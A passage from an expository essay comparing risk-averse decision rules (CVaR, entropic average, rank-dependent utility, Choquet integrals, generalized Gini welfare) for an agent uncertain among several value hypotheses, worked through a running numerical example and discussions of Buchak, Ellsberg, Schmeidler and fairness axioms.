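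With equal credences and α = 1/2, the worst half of A's probability is one third at 0 and one sixth at 9, for a weighted average of 3. B's average over its worst half is 4.33 and C's is 4, so B wins. If α is one third or less, each option's value is its minimum and C wins. If α is 1, the rule is the ordinary average. CVaR ignores improvements outside the worst α of the probability.

Value at risk is a single percentile of the scores. In *The connection between distortion risk measures and ordered weighted averaging operators*, Belles-Sampera, Merigó and colleagues (2012) show that the curve for value at risk jumps from 0 to 1 at one point. If five scores are equally likely, the earlier rule that puts all its weight on the second-worst score is an example of value at risk.

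Spectral risk measures give the designer more choice about how quickly the weight declines. If all the probability is laid out in a line from the worst score to the best, each point has a position u between 0 and 1. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) defines a spectral measure as the average of the scores along this line, weighted by a function φ(u) that is never negative, never increases and integrates to 1. For r(p) = p², φ(u) = 2(1 − u), so the weight falls linearly from 2 at the worst end to 0 at the best. For CVaR, φ is 1/α up to u = α and 0 afterwards. In general, φ(u) is the slope of r at 1 − u, so applying a smooth convex risk function directly to the scores gives a spectral measure.

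Every spectral measure is also a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The p² rule includes every level from 0 to 1, with a weight of 2α on level α. A simpler choice that also uses every score is half the mean plus half the CVaR at one third. With equal credences, this gives A, B and C values of 3.5, 4.67 and 4.17, so B ranks first.

The entropic average also runs from the mean to the minimum, but does not use ranks. Its formula is

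−(1/θ) × ln(Σ pᵢ e^(−θxᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the credence in hypothesis i, xᵢ is its score, and θ is a positive number that sets the level of caution. As θ approaches 0, the value approaches the mean, and as θ grows, it approaches the minimum. With equal credences and θ = 0.2, A, B and C are worth 4.35, 5.69 and 4.31, so B wins. Splitting a hypothesis makes no difference here either, because the terms for the two copies add up to the original term.

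The entropic average ranks options in the same way as expected utility with the concave utility function −e^(−θx), so how risk-averse it is depends on the size of the scores. If every score were ten times as large, the p² rule would still choose B, because all its values would also be ten times as large, but the entropic average with θ = 0.2 would choose C. A designer who changes the units must also change θ.

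Large losses affect the entropic average much more strongly than they affect the p² rule. Suppose an option scores −100 with probability 0.01 and 10 otherwise. Its mean is 8.9. Its value under the p² rule is 7.8, because that rule can at most double the weight on the loss. Its entropic average with θ = 0.2 is about −77.

The entropic average can also represent doubt about the credences. Jin and colleagues describe a related approach by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which a decision maker looks for the most damaging set of probabilities but penalizes sets far from the original. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, determines the size of the penalty.

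### Is it rational to weight outcomes this way?

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak treats decision theory as a theory of how to choose means to one's ends. How someone should value a gamble depends on more than how much they value each outcome and how likely each outcome is. They must also decide how far a gain in a better state can make up for a loss in a worse one. Buchak compares this to dividing benefits among one's possible future selves, and to balancing prudence against venturesomeness. Averaging is one answer, and Buchak sees no special reason to prefer it to the others.

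In the Allais paradox, many people make a set of choices that expected utility theory does not allow. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.10 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second implies that it is less.

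REU allows both preferences. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². The options in the first pair are then worth 0.02 and 0.0121. In the second pair, the certain $1 million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.9901.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to such cases: rejecting expected utility theory, calling the preferences irrational, or describing the outcomes differently. In the second Allais choice, regret might make getting nothing after giving up a certain million worse than simply getting nothing. The preferences would then be consistent with expected utility theory. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that redescribing outcomes can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows.

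In the running example, with equal credences and r(p) = p², the worst, middle and best scores get weights of 5/3, 1 and 1/3 times their credences. Multiplying the scores by these factors turns A's into 0, 9 and 4, which average 4.33, and B's into 5, 7 and 3, which average 5. These averages are the options' REU values. H2 gives both options a 9, but it counts as 9 in A, where it is the middle score, and as 3 in B, where it is the best.

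This flexibility weakens the reply. If an outcome's utility may depend on everything else that could have happened, expected utility theory rules out very little, so its defenders need to say which differences between outcomes are genuine. Regret is a plausible example for a person who has lost a million dollars. A genuine difference is harder to find for value hypotheses. If H2 is correct, B deserves a 9, and a low score under H1 does not make B any worse.

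In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects Pettigrew's argument and responds to Rachael Briggs, who argues that people who follow REU lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Another problem is whether people who follow REU would still follow their plans after learning something new.

Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* answers an objection by Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who point out that money is itself a gamble over the things it might lead to. They argue that taking this into account makes it hard to explain the Allais preferences with REU. An agent with several reward functions faces a similar question, because each score in its table may be an average over many possible runs. Suppose A's 12 under H1 is an even chance of 24 or 0. The designer has to decide whether to apply the cautious weighting p² only to the hypotheses, which makes A worth 4.33, or to every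 possible result, which makes it worth 2.67.

### Infinite weight on the worst score

Maximin violates Buchak's requirement that every possible improvement count for something. Easwaran shows that an agent can put the worst score first and still meet this requirement if the risk function has an infinite range instead of the range from 0 to 1. A larger finite range would add nothing new, since multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

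The function R(p) = −ln(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. This gives the worst score infinite weight, so the agent always chooses the option with the higher minimum, which here is C. When two options have the same minimum, the agent compares their other scores. For example, if a new option D scores 3, 3 and 14 under equally likely hypotheses, B and D tie under maximin because both have a minimum of 3. Under Easwaran's rule, B's higher scores add 4 × ln 3 + 2 × ln 1.5 = 5.21 and D's add 11 × ln 1.5 = 4.46, so the agent chooses B, although D has the higher average.

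Different functions with infinite weight on the worst score can break ties differently. Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a gamble that gives 2, x or 0 with equal probability. Ordinary averaging makes the two gambles equal when x is 1, the logarithmic function when x is about 0.83, and a function based on the tangent when x is about 0.73. The tangent function is therefore more cautious than the logarithmic one in this comparison.

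Leximin is another way to break ties. It compares the worst scores, then the next worst, and so on until two scores differ, however slightly. It ignores the sizes of the differences, and no real-valued risk function can reproduce it. Easwaran's rule violates only two of Buchak's axioms, the ones that prevent any outcome from having infinite weight, while leximin and maximin violate more. But a function that gives infinite weight to both the best and the worst scores cannot compare A with C, because A has the higher maximum and C has the higher minimum.

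Infinite weight also means that a low credence no longer limits a hypothesis's influence. With p², a credence of one in a million in H3 would give A's 0 a weight of about two in a million. With the logarithmic function, that 0 is enough to make A lose to C.

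## Choquet integrals and hypotheses that overlap

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) gives a set of hypotheses a weight that depends only on their combined credence. But an agent may also know how its hypotheses are related. For example, two reward models trained on much the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so a high score from both is little better than a high score from one. To account for this, the agent needs a rule that can give each set of hypotheses its own weight.

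### Weights on sets of hypotheses

A capacity is a function v that gives each set of hypotheses a number from 0 to 1. The empty set gets 0, the full set gets 1, and adding a hypothesis to a set never lowers its number. The number for a pair of hypotheses need not equal the sum of their separate numbers.

Suppose H1 and H2 are near-duplicates, and the designer chooses this capacity:

- v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0.4
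- v(1,2) = 0.45
- v(1,3) = v(2,3) = 0.8
- v(1,2,3) = 1

Adding H2 to H1 raises the weight by only 0.05, whereas adding H3 to H1 raises it by 0.4.

The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1953, is the average of an option's scores with respect to a capacity. The agent adds up the scores from the worst, as in REU, but multiplies each increase by the capacity of the set of hypotheses that score at least that well. If Sᵢ is the set of hypotheses in positions i to n, the value is

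x₍₁₎ + v(S₂) × (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎) + … + v(Sₙ) × (x₍ₙ₎ − x₍ₙ₋₁₎).

Option A scores 0 under H3, 9 under H2 and 12 under H1. It gains the first 9 points under both H1 and H2, and the last 3 only under H1.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 9 × v(1,2) + 3 × v(1) = 0 + 4.05 + 1.2 | 5.25 |
| B | 3 + 4 × v(2,3) + 2 × v(2) = 3 + 3.2 + 0.8 | 7.0 |
| C | 4 + 1 × v(2) = 4 + 0.4 | 4.4 |

B wins because it does well under H2 and H3, which do not overlap, while A does well only under the two near-duplicates.

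The calculation also weights each hypothesis by the amount it adds to the capacity of the hypotheses ranked above it. The weights on H1, H2 and H3 are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55 in A, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in B. Timonin (2018) points out in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* that the integral is an ordinary weighted sum among options with the same ranking of hypotheses. Three hypotheses have six possible rankings, so a capacity gives at most six sets of weights. The ranking makes sense only if the hypotheses share a scale.

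### Familiar rules as special cases

The rules in the previous sections are Choquet integrals with particular capacities.

| Capacity of a set | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total credence, with 1/3 on each hypothesis | Mean | 7 | 6.33 | 4.33 |
| 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for a set of one, two or three | OWA with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Square of total credence, with credences 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | REU | 8.37 | 3.82 | 4.09 |
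| The near-duplicate capacity | None of the above | 5.25 | 7.0 | 4.4 |

A capacity is additive if the capacity of any set is the sum of its members' capacities, and the integral is then a weighted mean. If the capacity depends only on how many hypotheses a set contains, the integral is an OWA rule, as Grabisch and Labreuche (2010) set out in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals in multi-criteria decision aid*. The capacities of sets of one, two and three hypotheses are then the running totals of the rank weights, counted from the best position. If the capacity is a transformed probability, r(P(S)), the integral is rank-dependent utility. Jin and colleagues note that the general model, Choquet expected utility, also allows capacities that are not transformed probabilities.

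No strictly increasing risk function can produce the near-duplicate capacity. Since v(1) and v(3) are equal, H1 and H3 would need equal credences. Adding H2 to either one would then give the same total credence, so v(1,2) and v(2,3) would also have to be equal. But v(1,2) is 0.45 and v(2,3) is 0.8.

### Ellsberg's urns and comonotonic independence

Economists adopted capacities to explain a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Gilboa (1987) recounts the example in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn and a color, draws a ball from that urn, and wins $10 if the ball is the chosen color.

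Many people don't mind which color they bet on but prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one. No probabilities can explain this preference, because each color would have to be less likely to come from the unknown urn than from the known one. The two probabilities for the unknown urn would then add up to less than 1, although every ball is red or black. REU can't explain the preference either, because a risk function never ranks a less likely win above a more likely one.

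A capacity can give each color a weight of 0.5 in the known urn and 0.4 in the unknown one, so the bets are worth 5 and 4. The weights for the unknown urn add up to only 0.8, and the missing 0.2 reflects how little the person knows about that urn. Similarly, an agent's credence of one half in a value hypothesis may come from a large body of evidence or from having no idea.

The choices also violate statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some states of the world, changing that shared result should not affect which option is better.

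| Bet | Known red, unknown red | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red | Known black, unknown black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, unknown urn | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Black, unknown urn | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Black, known urn | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first two bets differ only in the two middle columns, and so do the last two. In those columns, the first bet pays the same as the third and the second pays the same as the fourth. Anyone who prefers red from the known urn to red from the unknown urn should therefore prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known one. People who avoid the unknown urn instead prefer the known urn for both colors.

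Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, found a condition weaker than the usual independence axiom that permits these choices. The usual axiom applies to mixtures, in which a chance device such as a coin decides which of two options the person gets. If f is better than g, then a mixture of f with a third option h must be better than a mixture of g with h in the same proportions.

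Suppose a person flips a fair coin to choose between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. The person wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so this mixture of the two bets is as good as a bet on the known urn. Someone who is indifferent between the two unknown bets should, by independence, be indifferent between either bet and the mixture. But a person who dislikes the unknown urn prefers the mixture, because it hedges against the urn's unknown contents.

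Schmeidler's comonotonic independence axiom requires independence only among comonotonic options, which rank the states in the same order and so cannot hedge one another. The two bets on the unknown urn rank its colors in opposite orders, so the axiom does not apply to them.

Schmeidler's theorem assumes little beyond comonotonic independence. The person must rank all options consistently and not be indifferent to everything, and the ranking must be continuous and respect improvements in any state. Then there is a utility function and exactly one capacity for which the person always prefers the option with the higher Choquet expected utility.

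Schmeidler's proof relies on chance devices with known probabilities. Gilboa derived a similar result without them and interpreted Ellsberg's choices as evidence that the weight of an event depends on which other events are better or worse. Chew and Wakker (1996) restricted Savage's sure-thing principle in the same way, so that it applies only to comonotonic options.

Comonotonic independence allows an agent to dislike hedges as well as like them. With the near-duplicate capacity, an option that scores 10 under H1 and 0 otherwise is worth 4, and so is one that scores 10 under H2 and 0 otherwise. An even mixture of the two scores 5 under H1 and H2 and 0 otherwise, and is worth only 2.25. The agent is cautious only if the capacity meets a further condition.

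### The lowest expected score over a range of credences

The condition is convexity. A capacity is convex if, for all sets S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Equivalently, a hypothesis adds at least as much to a large set as to any smaller set inside it. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) note in *RIGA* that convexity favors balanced options when higher scores are better. This means that if several options are equally good, their average is at least as good as each of them.

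When the capacity v is convex, an option's Choquet integral is also its worst-case expected score. This is the lowest expected score over all probability distributions that give every set S of hypotheses a probability of at least v(S).

1. Take any of these distributions, p. Its expected score can be added up from the worst score, with p(Sᵢ) in place of v(Sᵢ). Since p(Sᵢ) is at least v(Sᵢ) and no increase is negative, the expected score is at least the Choquet integral.
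2. The weights that the integral gives the hypotheses are never negative and add up to 1. They form a distribution q whose expected score for this option is exactly the Choquet integral.
3. It remains to show that q gives every set S at least v(S). List the hypotheses from the best score to the worst, and build up S by adding its members in that order. By convexity, each member adds no more to the earlier members of S than it adds to all the hypotheses above it in the list. The second amount is its weight in q, so v(S) is at most q(S).

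The rule is therefore a case of maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler also proposed in 1989. Jin and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as evaluating each option by its worst expected utility over a set of probability models.

For OWA, the capacity is convex when the weights fall from the worst position to the best. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every hypothesis must have a probability of at least 0.2 and every pair at least 0.5, so no hypothesis can have more than 0.5. The corners of the set of allowed probability distributions are the six permutations of the weights. An expected score changes linearly with the probabilities, so its lowest value is always at a corner.

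| Credences in H1, H2, H3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Lowest | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

The lowest values are the earlier OWA values. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) use this minimum over permutations to define a fairness measure for the scores of participants such as taxi drivers.

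This is one answer to the earlier objection that no single set of credences produces weights that change from row to row. The agent has one fixed range of credences and evaluates each option at the least favorable point in it. That point gives H3 a credence of 0.5 for A, and H1 a credence of 0.5 for B. A designer can then defend the weights by arguing that the evidence only narrows the credences to between 0.2 and 0.5. The mean corresponds to a range with a single point, and the minimum to a range that includes every possible distribution. The designer still has to explain why the agent should plan for the least favorable point.

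REU with a convex risk function has the same interpretation, because transforming a probability with a convex function gives a convex capacity. For conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, the range contains every distribution in which no hypothesis has more than 1/α times its original credence.

The interpretation fails for the near-duplicate capacity. Convexity would require v(1,2) to be at least v(1) + v(2) = 0.8, but it is only 0.45. No probability distribution meets the conditions, since three hypotheses with at least 0.4 each would total at least 1.2. The rule meant to correct for overlap therefore cannot be justified as caution about uncertain credences.

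### Two kinds of overlap

In *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch and Roubens call two criteria redundant if satisfying either one is almost as good as satisfying both, and complementary if satisfying only one is worth little. They measure this with an interaction index, which is negative for redundant criteria and positive for complementary ones. For H1 and H2, we take what the two add jointly and subtract what each adds alone. The difference is 0.45 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.35 without H3 and −0.2 with H3 already in the set, so the index is their average, −0.275. The other two pairs have an index of 0.075.

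A hypothesis's overall importance is given by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average amount the hypothesis adds to the capacity over all the orders in which the hypotheses could join. Each hypothesis has a capacity of 0.4 on its own, but H1 and H2 have Shapley values of 0.275 each and H3 has 0.45.

Redundancy suits criteria that measure the same thing twice better than it suits rival hypotheses. Suppose an option scores 10 if H1 is correct and 0 otherwise. Under the near-duplicate capacity, its value is 4, rising to only 4.5 if it also scores 10 under H2. But exactly one hypothesis is correct, so the chance of scoring the 10 under H1 is the credence in H1, however similar H2 is. An agent that regards H1 and H2 as versions of one hypothesis could give them credences of one quarter each and H3 one half. The option's expected score is then 2.5 if it scores 10 only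 under H1, and 5 if it also scores 10 under H2.

A different kind of overlap arises when the evidence supports "H1 or H2" without favoring either. To represent it, the agent can rewrite the capacity as a set of masses, one for each set of hypotheses. The mass of a set is the part of its capacity that its smaller subsets do not account for:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all sets T inside S.

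The Choquet integral is then the sum, over all sets of hypotheses, of each set's mass times the option's worst score within that set. The near-duplicate capacity has a mass of 0.4 on each hypothesis, −0.35 on H1 and H2 together, 0.15 on all three, and 0 on the other pairs. B's value is 0.4 × (3 + 9 + 7) − 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 = 7.0. The negative mass removes some of the score that the near-duplicates H1 and H2 both give.

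If no mass is negative, the capacity is called a belief function, and Benabbou and colleagues note that it must be convex. Suppose the agent puts a mass of 0.5 on H3, 0.1 on each of H1 and H2, and 0.3 on the pair H1 and H2, because that much of its evidence does not distinguish between them. The pair's 0.3 is multiplied by the lower of the H1 and H2 scores, so A is worth 0.1 × 12 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.8. B is worth 5.6 and C is worth 4.1. B wins again, but H1 and H2 now have a positive interaction.

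OWA can also arise from evidence of this kind. *Robust optimization with belief functions* (2023) proves that if every set of a given size has the same mass and all other sets have none, the lowest expected value is an OWA rule. With three hypotheses and a mass of one third on each pair, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The example weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to a mass of 0.2 on each hypothesis, 0.1 on each pair and 0.1 on all three.

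A capacity can also give one hypothesis a veto. Grabisch and Roubens show that if every set without a certain criterion has a capacity of 0, an option's value can never exceed its score under that criterion. If H3 has a veto, A is worth 0 and C is worth at most 4, whatever the remaining numbers are. Maximin lets any hypothesis block an option, but here only H3 can. A designer might want this for a hypothesis that prohibits certain acts, but the veto applies even if the agent has very little credence in that hypothesis.

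### Where the numbers could come from

A set of n hypotheses has 2ⁿ subsets, and only the empty and full sets have fixed capacities. The designer must therefore supply the other 2ⁿ − 2 numbers, which is 6 for three hypotheses, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

One remedy is a 2-additive capacity, in which every set of more than two hypotheses has a mass of 0. Benabbou and colleagues count (n² + n)/2 masses, one for each hypothesis and one for each pair, which gives 55 for ten hypotheses and 210 for twenty. The masses must add up to 1, so the last one is determined by the others.

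The near-duplicate capacity is not 2-additive, since it puts a mass of 0.15 on the set of all three hypotheses. A 2-additive capacity with the same Shapley values and interaction indices gives 0.375 to each hypothesis, 0.475 to the pair H1 and H2, and 0.825 to each of the other two pairs. With this capacity, A, B and C are worth 5.4, 7.05 and 4.38, almost the same as before.

Grabisch and Roubens also give a formula for 2-additive capacities that separates the effects of the pairs. Pairs with positive interaction contribute the lower of their two scores, pairs with negative interaction contribute the higher, and the remaining weight goes to the individual scores. B's value is

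0.275 × max(3, 9) + 0.075 × min(3, 7) + 0.075 × min(9, 7) + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.375 × 7 = 7.05.

The maximum is dangerous if H1 and H2 are learned reward models. If H2's score of 9 for B is an error, H1's score of 3 is a warning, but the formula gives it little weight. As with averaging, an agent that searches for high scores is likely to find such errors.

A decision maker can set the capacity's values by judging imaginary options. The capacity of a set is the value of an option that scores 1 under every hypothesis in the set and 0 under the others. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a procedure in which a person says how much more attractive some of these options are than others. The Choquet integral then gives every other option a value by linear interpolation, using as few imaginary options as possible for each. But ten hypotheses would require judgments about 1,022 imaginary options,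 and Grabisch and Roubens question what the resulting numbers would mean.

Another method infers the capacity from the overall scores a person gives to realistic options. Grabisch and Roubens report that with too few examples, many capacities fit equally well, and the fitting program may choose an implausible one with many numbers close to 0 or 1. Grabisch's alternative algorithm starts from the equal-weight mean and, if the examples do not affect a number, keeps that number as close as possible to its starting value.

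Benabbou and colleagues avoid estimating the whole capacity. Their program asks a person to compare two options at a time and keeps track of every capacity consistent with the answers. In each round, it stops asking once one option is close to the best found so far under every remaining capacity. It then uses the remaining capacities to look for new options, and ends the search after a fixed number of rounds. The method also works for OWA weights, and needed at most 25 comparisons in route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven objectives.

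These methods assume that the person answering has authority over the answer. A household has that authority when it says how much it cares about a toaster's price and evenness together. A designer who answers the same questions about value hypotheses is partly judging how plausible the hypotheses are, which is a matter of evidence, and partly deciding how cautious the agent should be. The method records only one number for each set of hypotheses, so readers can't tell how much of that number reflects plausibility and how much reflects caution.

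REU represents evidence with credences and caution with a separate risk function. If the near-duplicates have credences of one quarter each, H3 has one half, and r(p) = p², then A, B and C are worth 2.44, 5.38 and 4.06. B still ranks first, and the designer supplies two credences and a risk function instead of six capacity values. A more general capacity is worth the extra effort mainly when the evidence supports only a range of credences, as with Ellsberg's second urn.

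## Generalized Gini welfare and the case for it among people

Suppose the three columns of the running example now stand for three people, so that option A gives them welfare levels of 12, 9 and 0. Rank weights then determine how much the worst-off person's welfare counts compared with everyone else's. Economists use generalized Gini welfare functions for this purpose, which Weymark (1981) introduced in *Generalized gini inequality indices*. These are OWA rules whose weights fall from the worst-off person to the best-off. The example weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit this definition, but those of the median and the Hurwicz mix do not.

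### The Gini index and the Lorenz curve

The family takes its name from the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. The index is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has nearly all the income. The standard Gini welfare function gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next a weight of 3, then 5 and so on, and divides each weight by the sum of the weights. For three people, the weights from worst-off to best-off are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the same as those from the r² curve.

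This welfare function equals the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini index. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) uses the formula to split a policy's effect into a change in the mean and a change in inequality. Replacing A with B lowers the mean by 0.67 but cuts the loss from inequality from 2.67 to 1.33, so Gini welfare rises by 0.67.

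A Lorenz curve shows this in more detail by ordering people from worst off to best off and plotting the share of the total that each bottom fraction holds. In A, the bottom third has nothing and the bottom two thirds have 43%. The generalized Lorenz curve multiplies these shares by the mean, so it also reflects the size of the total. With three people, comparing two generalized Lorenz curves means comparing the running totals in this table.

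| Option | Lowest | Lowest two | All three | Mean | Gini index | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 21 | 7 | 0.381 | 4.33 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 19 | 6.33 | 0.211 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 13 | 4.33 | 0.051 | 4.11 |

If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the running totals, the value of an option under any rank weights is

(w₁ − w₂) × S₁ + (w₂ − w₃) × S₂ + w₃ × S₃.

When the weights are positive and falling, all three multipliers are positive, so an option with higher running totals at every position wins under every rule in the family. Economists call this pattern of higher totals generalized Lorenz dominance. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) credits Shorrocks and Kakwani with proving that the dominant option also wins under a much wider range of welfare functions, including ones that do not use ranks.

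None of the three options dominates another. B's first two totals are higher than A's but its third is lower, and C exceeds B only in the first. The choice therefore depends on the weights.

### Three fairness axioms

In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) use this family to train agents whose decisions affect several users. They require a fair solution to be efficient, impartial and equitable, and each requirement corresponds to a different feature of the rule.

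Efficiency means that raising one person's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement. Like any OWA rule, a generalized Gini rule satisfies this condition if all its weights are positive. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) calls the condition strong Pareto and distinguishes it from weak Pareto, which requires only that raising everyone's welfare is an improvement. Maximin satisfies weak Pareto but not strong Pareto, because it gives no weight to anyone above the worst-off person.

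Impartiality means that it does not matter who has which level of welfare. Every OWA rule has this property, because it is symmetric.

Equity is the transfer principle, also called the Pigou-Dalton principle. Moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, must be an improvement. For example, moving 2 points from A's best-off person to the worst-off changes 12, 9 and 0 into 10, 9 and 2. The Gini value rises by 2 × (5/9 − 1/9) = 0.89. Falling weights guarantee an increase for every such transfer, and the running totals show why:

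1. Sᵢ is the smallest total that any i people have between them.
2. A transfer cannot lower the total of a group that includes both people, neither of them, or only the recipient.
3. A group that includes only the giver loses welfare. But the giver still has at least as much as the recipient had before, so the group's new total is no lower than the old total of the same group with the recipient in the giver's place. It is therefore at least the old Sᵢ.
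4. No running total falls, and at least one rises. Since every multiplier in the formula is positive, the value rises.

The Hurwicz mix, with weights of 0.65, 0 and 0.35, violates the principle. Moving one point from A's best-off person to the middle one gives 11, 10 and 0, which lowers the value from 4.2 to 3.85.

Transfers leave the mean unchanged, so the mean satisfies a weaker version of the principle, under which a transfer must not make things worse. It fails the version that Siddique and colleagues use. They therefore require each weight to be strictly smaller than the one before. Such weights can approach those of the mean or maximin but never equal them.

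### Rank and absolute level

Other welfare functions, such as leximin, also satisfy the three axioms. Leximin compares the worst-off people first and moves up the list only to break ties, so it ranks 4, 4 and 5 above 3, 1,000 and 1,000. Under generalized Gini welfare with any fixed set of positive weights, a large enough gain to the better off can outweigh a loss to the worst off. Siddique and colleagues note that generalized Gini welfare approaches leximin as the ratio of each weight to the next grows without limit.

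Nash welfare multiplies people's welfare levels together, and satisfies the axioms as long as every level is above zero. A, B and C have products of 0, 189 and 80, so B wins. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out that multiplying one person's welfare by a constant in every option does not affect this ranking. The Gini rule, by contrast, would switch from B to A if the first person's numbers were ten times as large. But Nash welfare depends on where zero is. Adding 20 to every score raises A's product to 18,560 and B's to 18,009, so A wins. Under the Gini rule, every value rises by 20 and B stays first.

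Prioritarianism also gives more weight to the worse off, but a person's weight depends on their absolute level of welfare. It applies a concave function to each person's welfare and adds up the results. With the square root as that function, A, B and C are worth 6.46, 7.38 and 6.24. A person with a welfare of 4 contributes 2 to the total whether everyone else has 1 or 100. Rank weights would give that person more weight when everyone else has 100 than when everyone else has 1.

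The difference affects choices when some people have nothing at stake. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, gives an example with four people, for whom the standard Gini weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The choice is between giving the first two people 32 each and giving them 16 and 64. It doesn't affect the other two people's welfare.

| First two people | Others have 32 each | Others have 80 each |
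|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 32 | 44 |
| 16 and 64 | 27 | 47 |

Under generalized Gini welfare, the equal split ranks higher when the other two people have 32 each and lower when they have 80 each. The person with 64 is the best off in the first case, with a weight of only 1/16, but third from the top in the second, with a weight of 5/16. In both cases, adding up square roots ranks 16 and 64 above the equal split, and the two tie under Nash welfare because 16 × 64 = 32 × 32. Philosophers call a rule separable if people unaffected by a choice can never change the ranking. Generalized Gini welfare is therefore not separable, while prioritarianism is.

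Separability seems reasonable because it would be odd for a division between two people to depend on how rich a third is. Defenders of rank weights reply that the two people's claims depend on where they stand in society as a whole. *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions* (Araar and Duclos, 2001) combines the two approaches by applying a concave function to incomes and then weighting the results by rank.

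### Buchak's argument from behind the veil

The axioms do not justify the transfer principle or determine how steeply the weights should fall. Buchak argues for falling weights from a theory of rational choice. She uses a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, in which people choose how to organize society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Her argument has five premises.

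1. People behind the veil agree on how much welfare each position in society would give the person who occupies it. Buchak assumes this without argument. It provides both unit comparability and level comparability.
2. They treat themselves as equally likely to be each member of society. Buchak also assumes this without argument, as a way of giving everyone's interests the same initial weight. It is not meant as an estimate of anything.
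3. They maximize risk-weighted expected utility (REU).
4. They use the most cautious risk function that is reasonable.
5. What they would choose determines which distribution we ought to choose.

Each rank among people should therefore get the same weight that the most cautious reasonable risk function assigns to that rank among equally likely outcomes. If that function is r(p) = p², this gives the standard Gini rule.

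Buchak's earlier choice between a start-up and a dull job becomes a choice between two policies. Under Policy X, the start-up's probabilities become shares of the population, from the 20% of people with a welfare of 1 to the 1% with a welfare of 7. Policy Y gives everyone a welfare of 4. Harsanyi's people maximize expected utility and choose X. Rawls's people have no probabilities, so they apply maximin and choose Y. Buchak's people also choose Y if r(p) = p², but they would choose X if its benefits to the better off were large enough.

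The fourth premise is essential, because REU allows many risk functions. With r(p) = √p, they would choose X. Buchak defends the premise with the case of an acquaintance whose shoulder injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly help a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks that someone who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should choose ice for them. By contrast, no flavor is the default when you buy ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know.

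Buchak explains this default by what the chooser would have to justify afterwards. Anyone who ends up worse off than they would have been under another choice is owed a justification, and a stronger one if they are in a bad state, which rules out risk neutrality. But people who miss a large gain in a good state are also owed some justification, which rules out maximin. The same reasoning applies to citizens who could have done better under a different policy.

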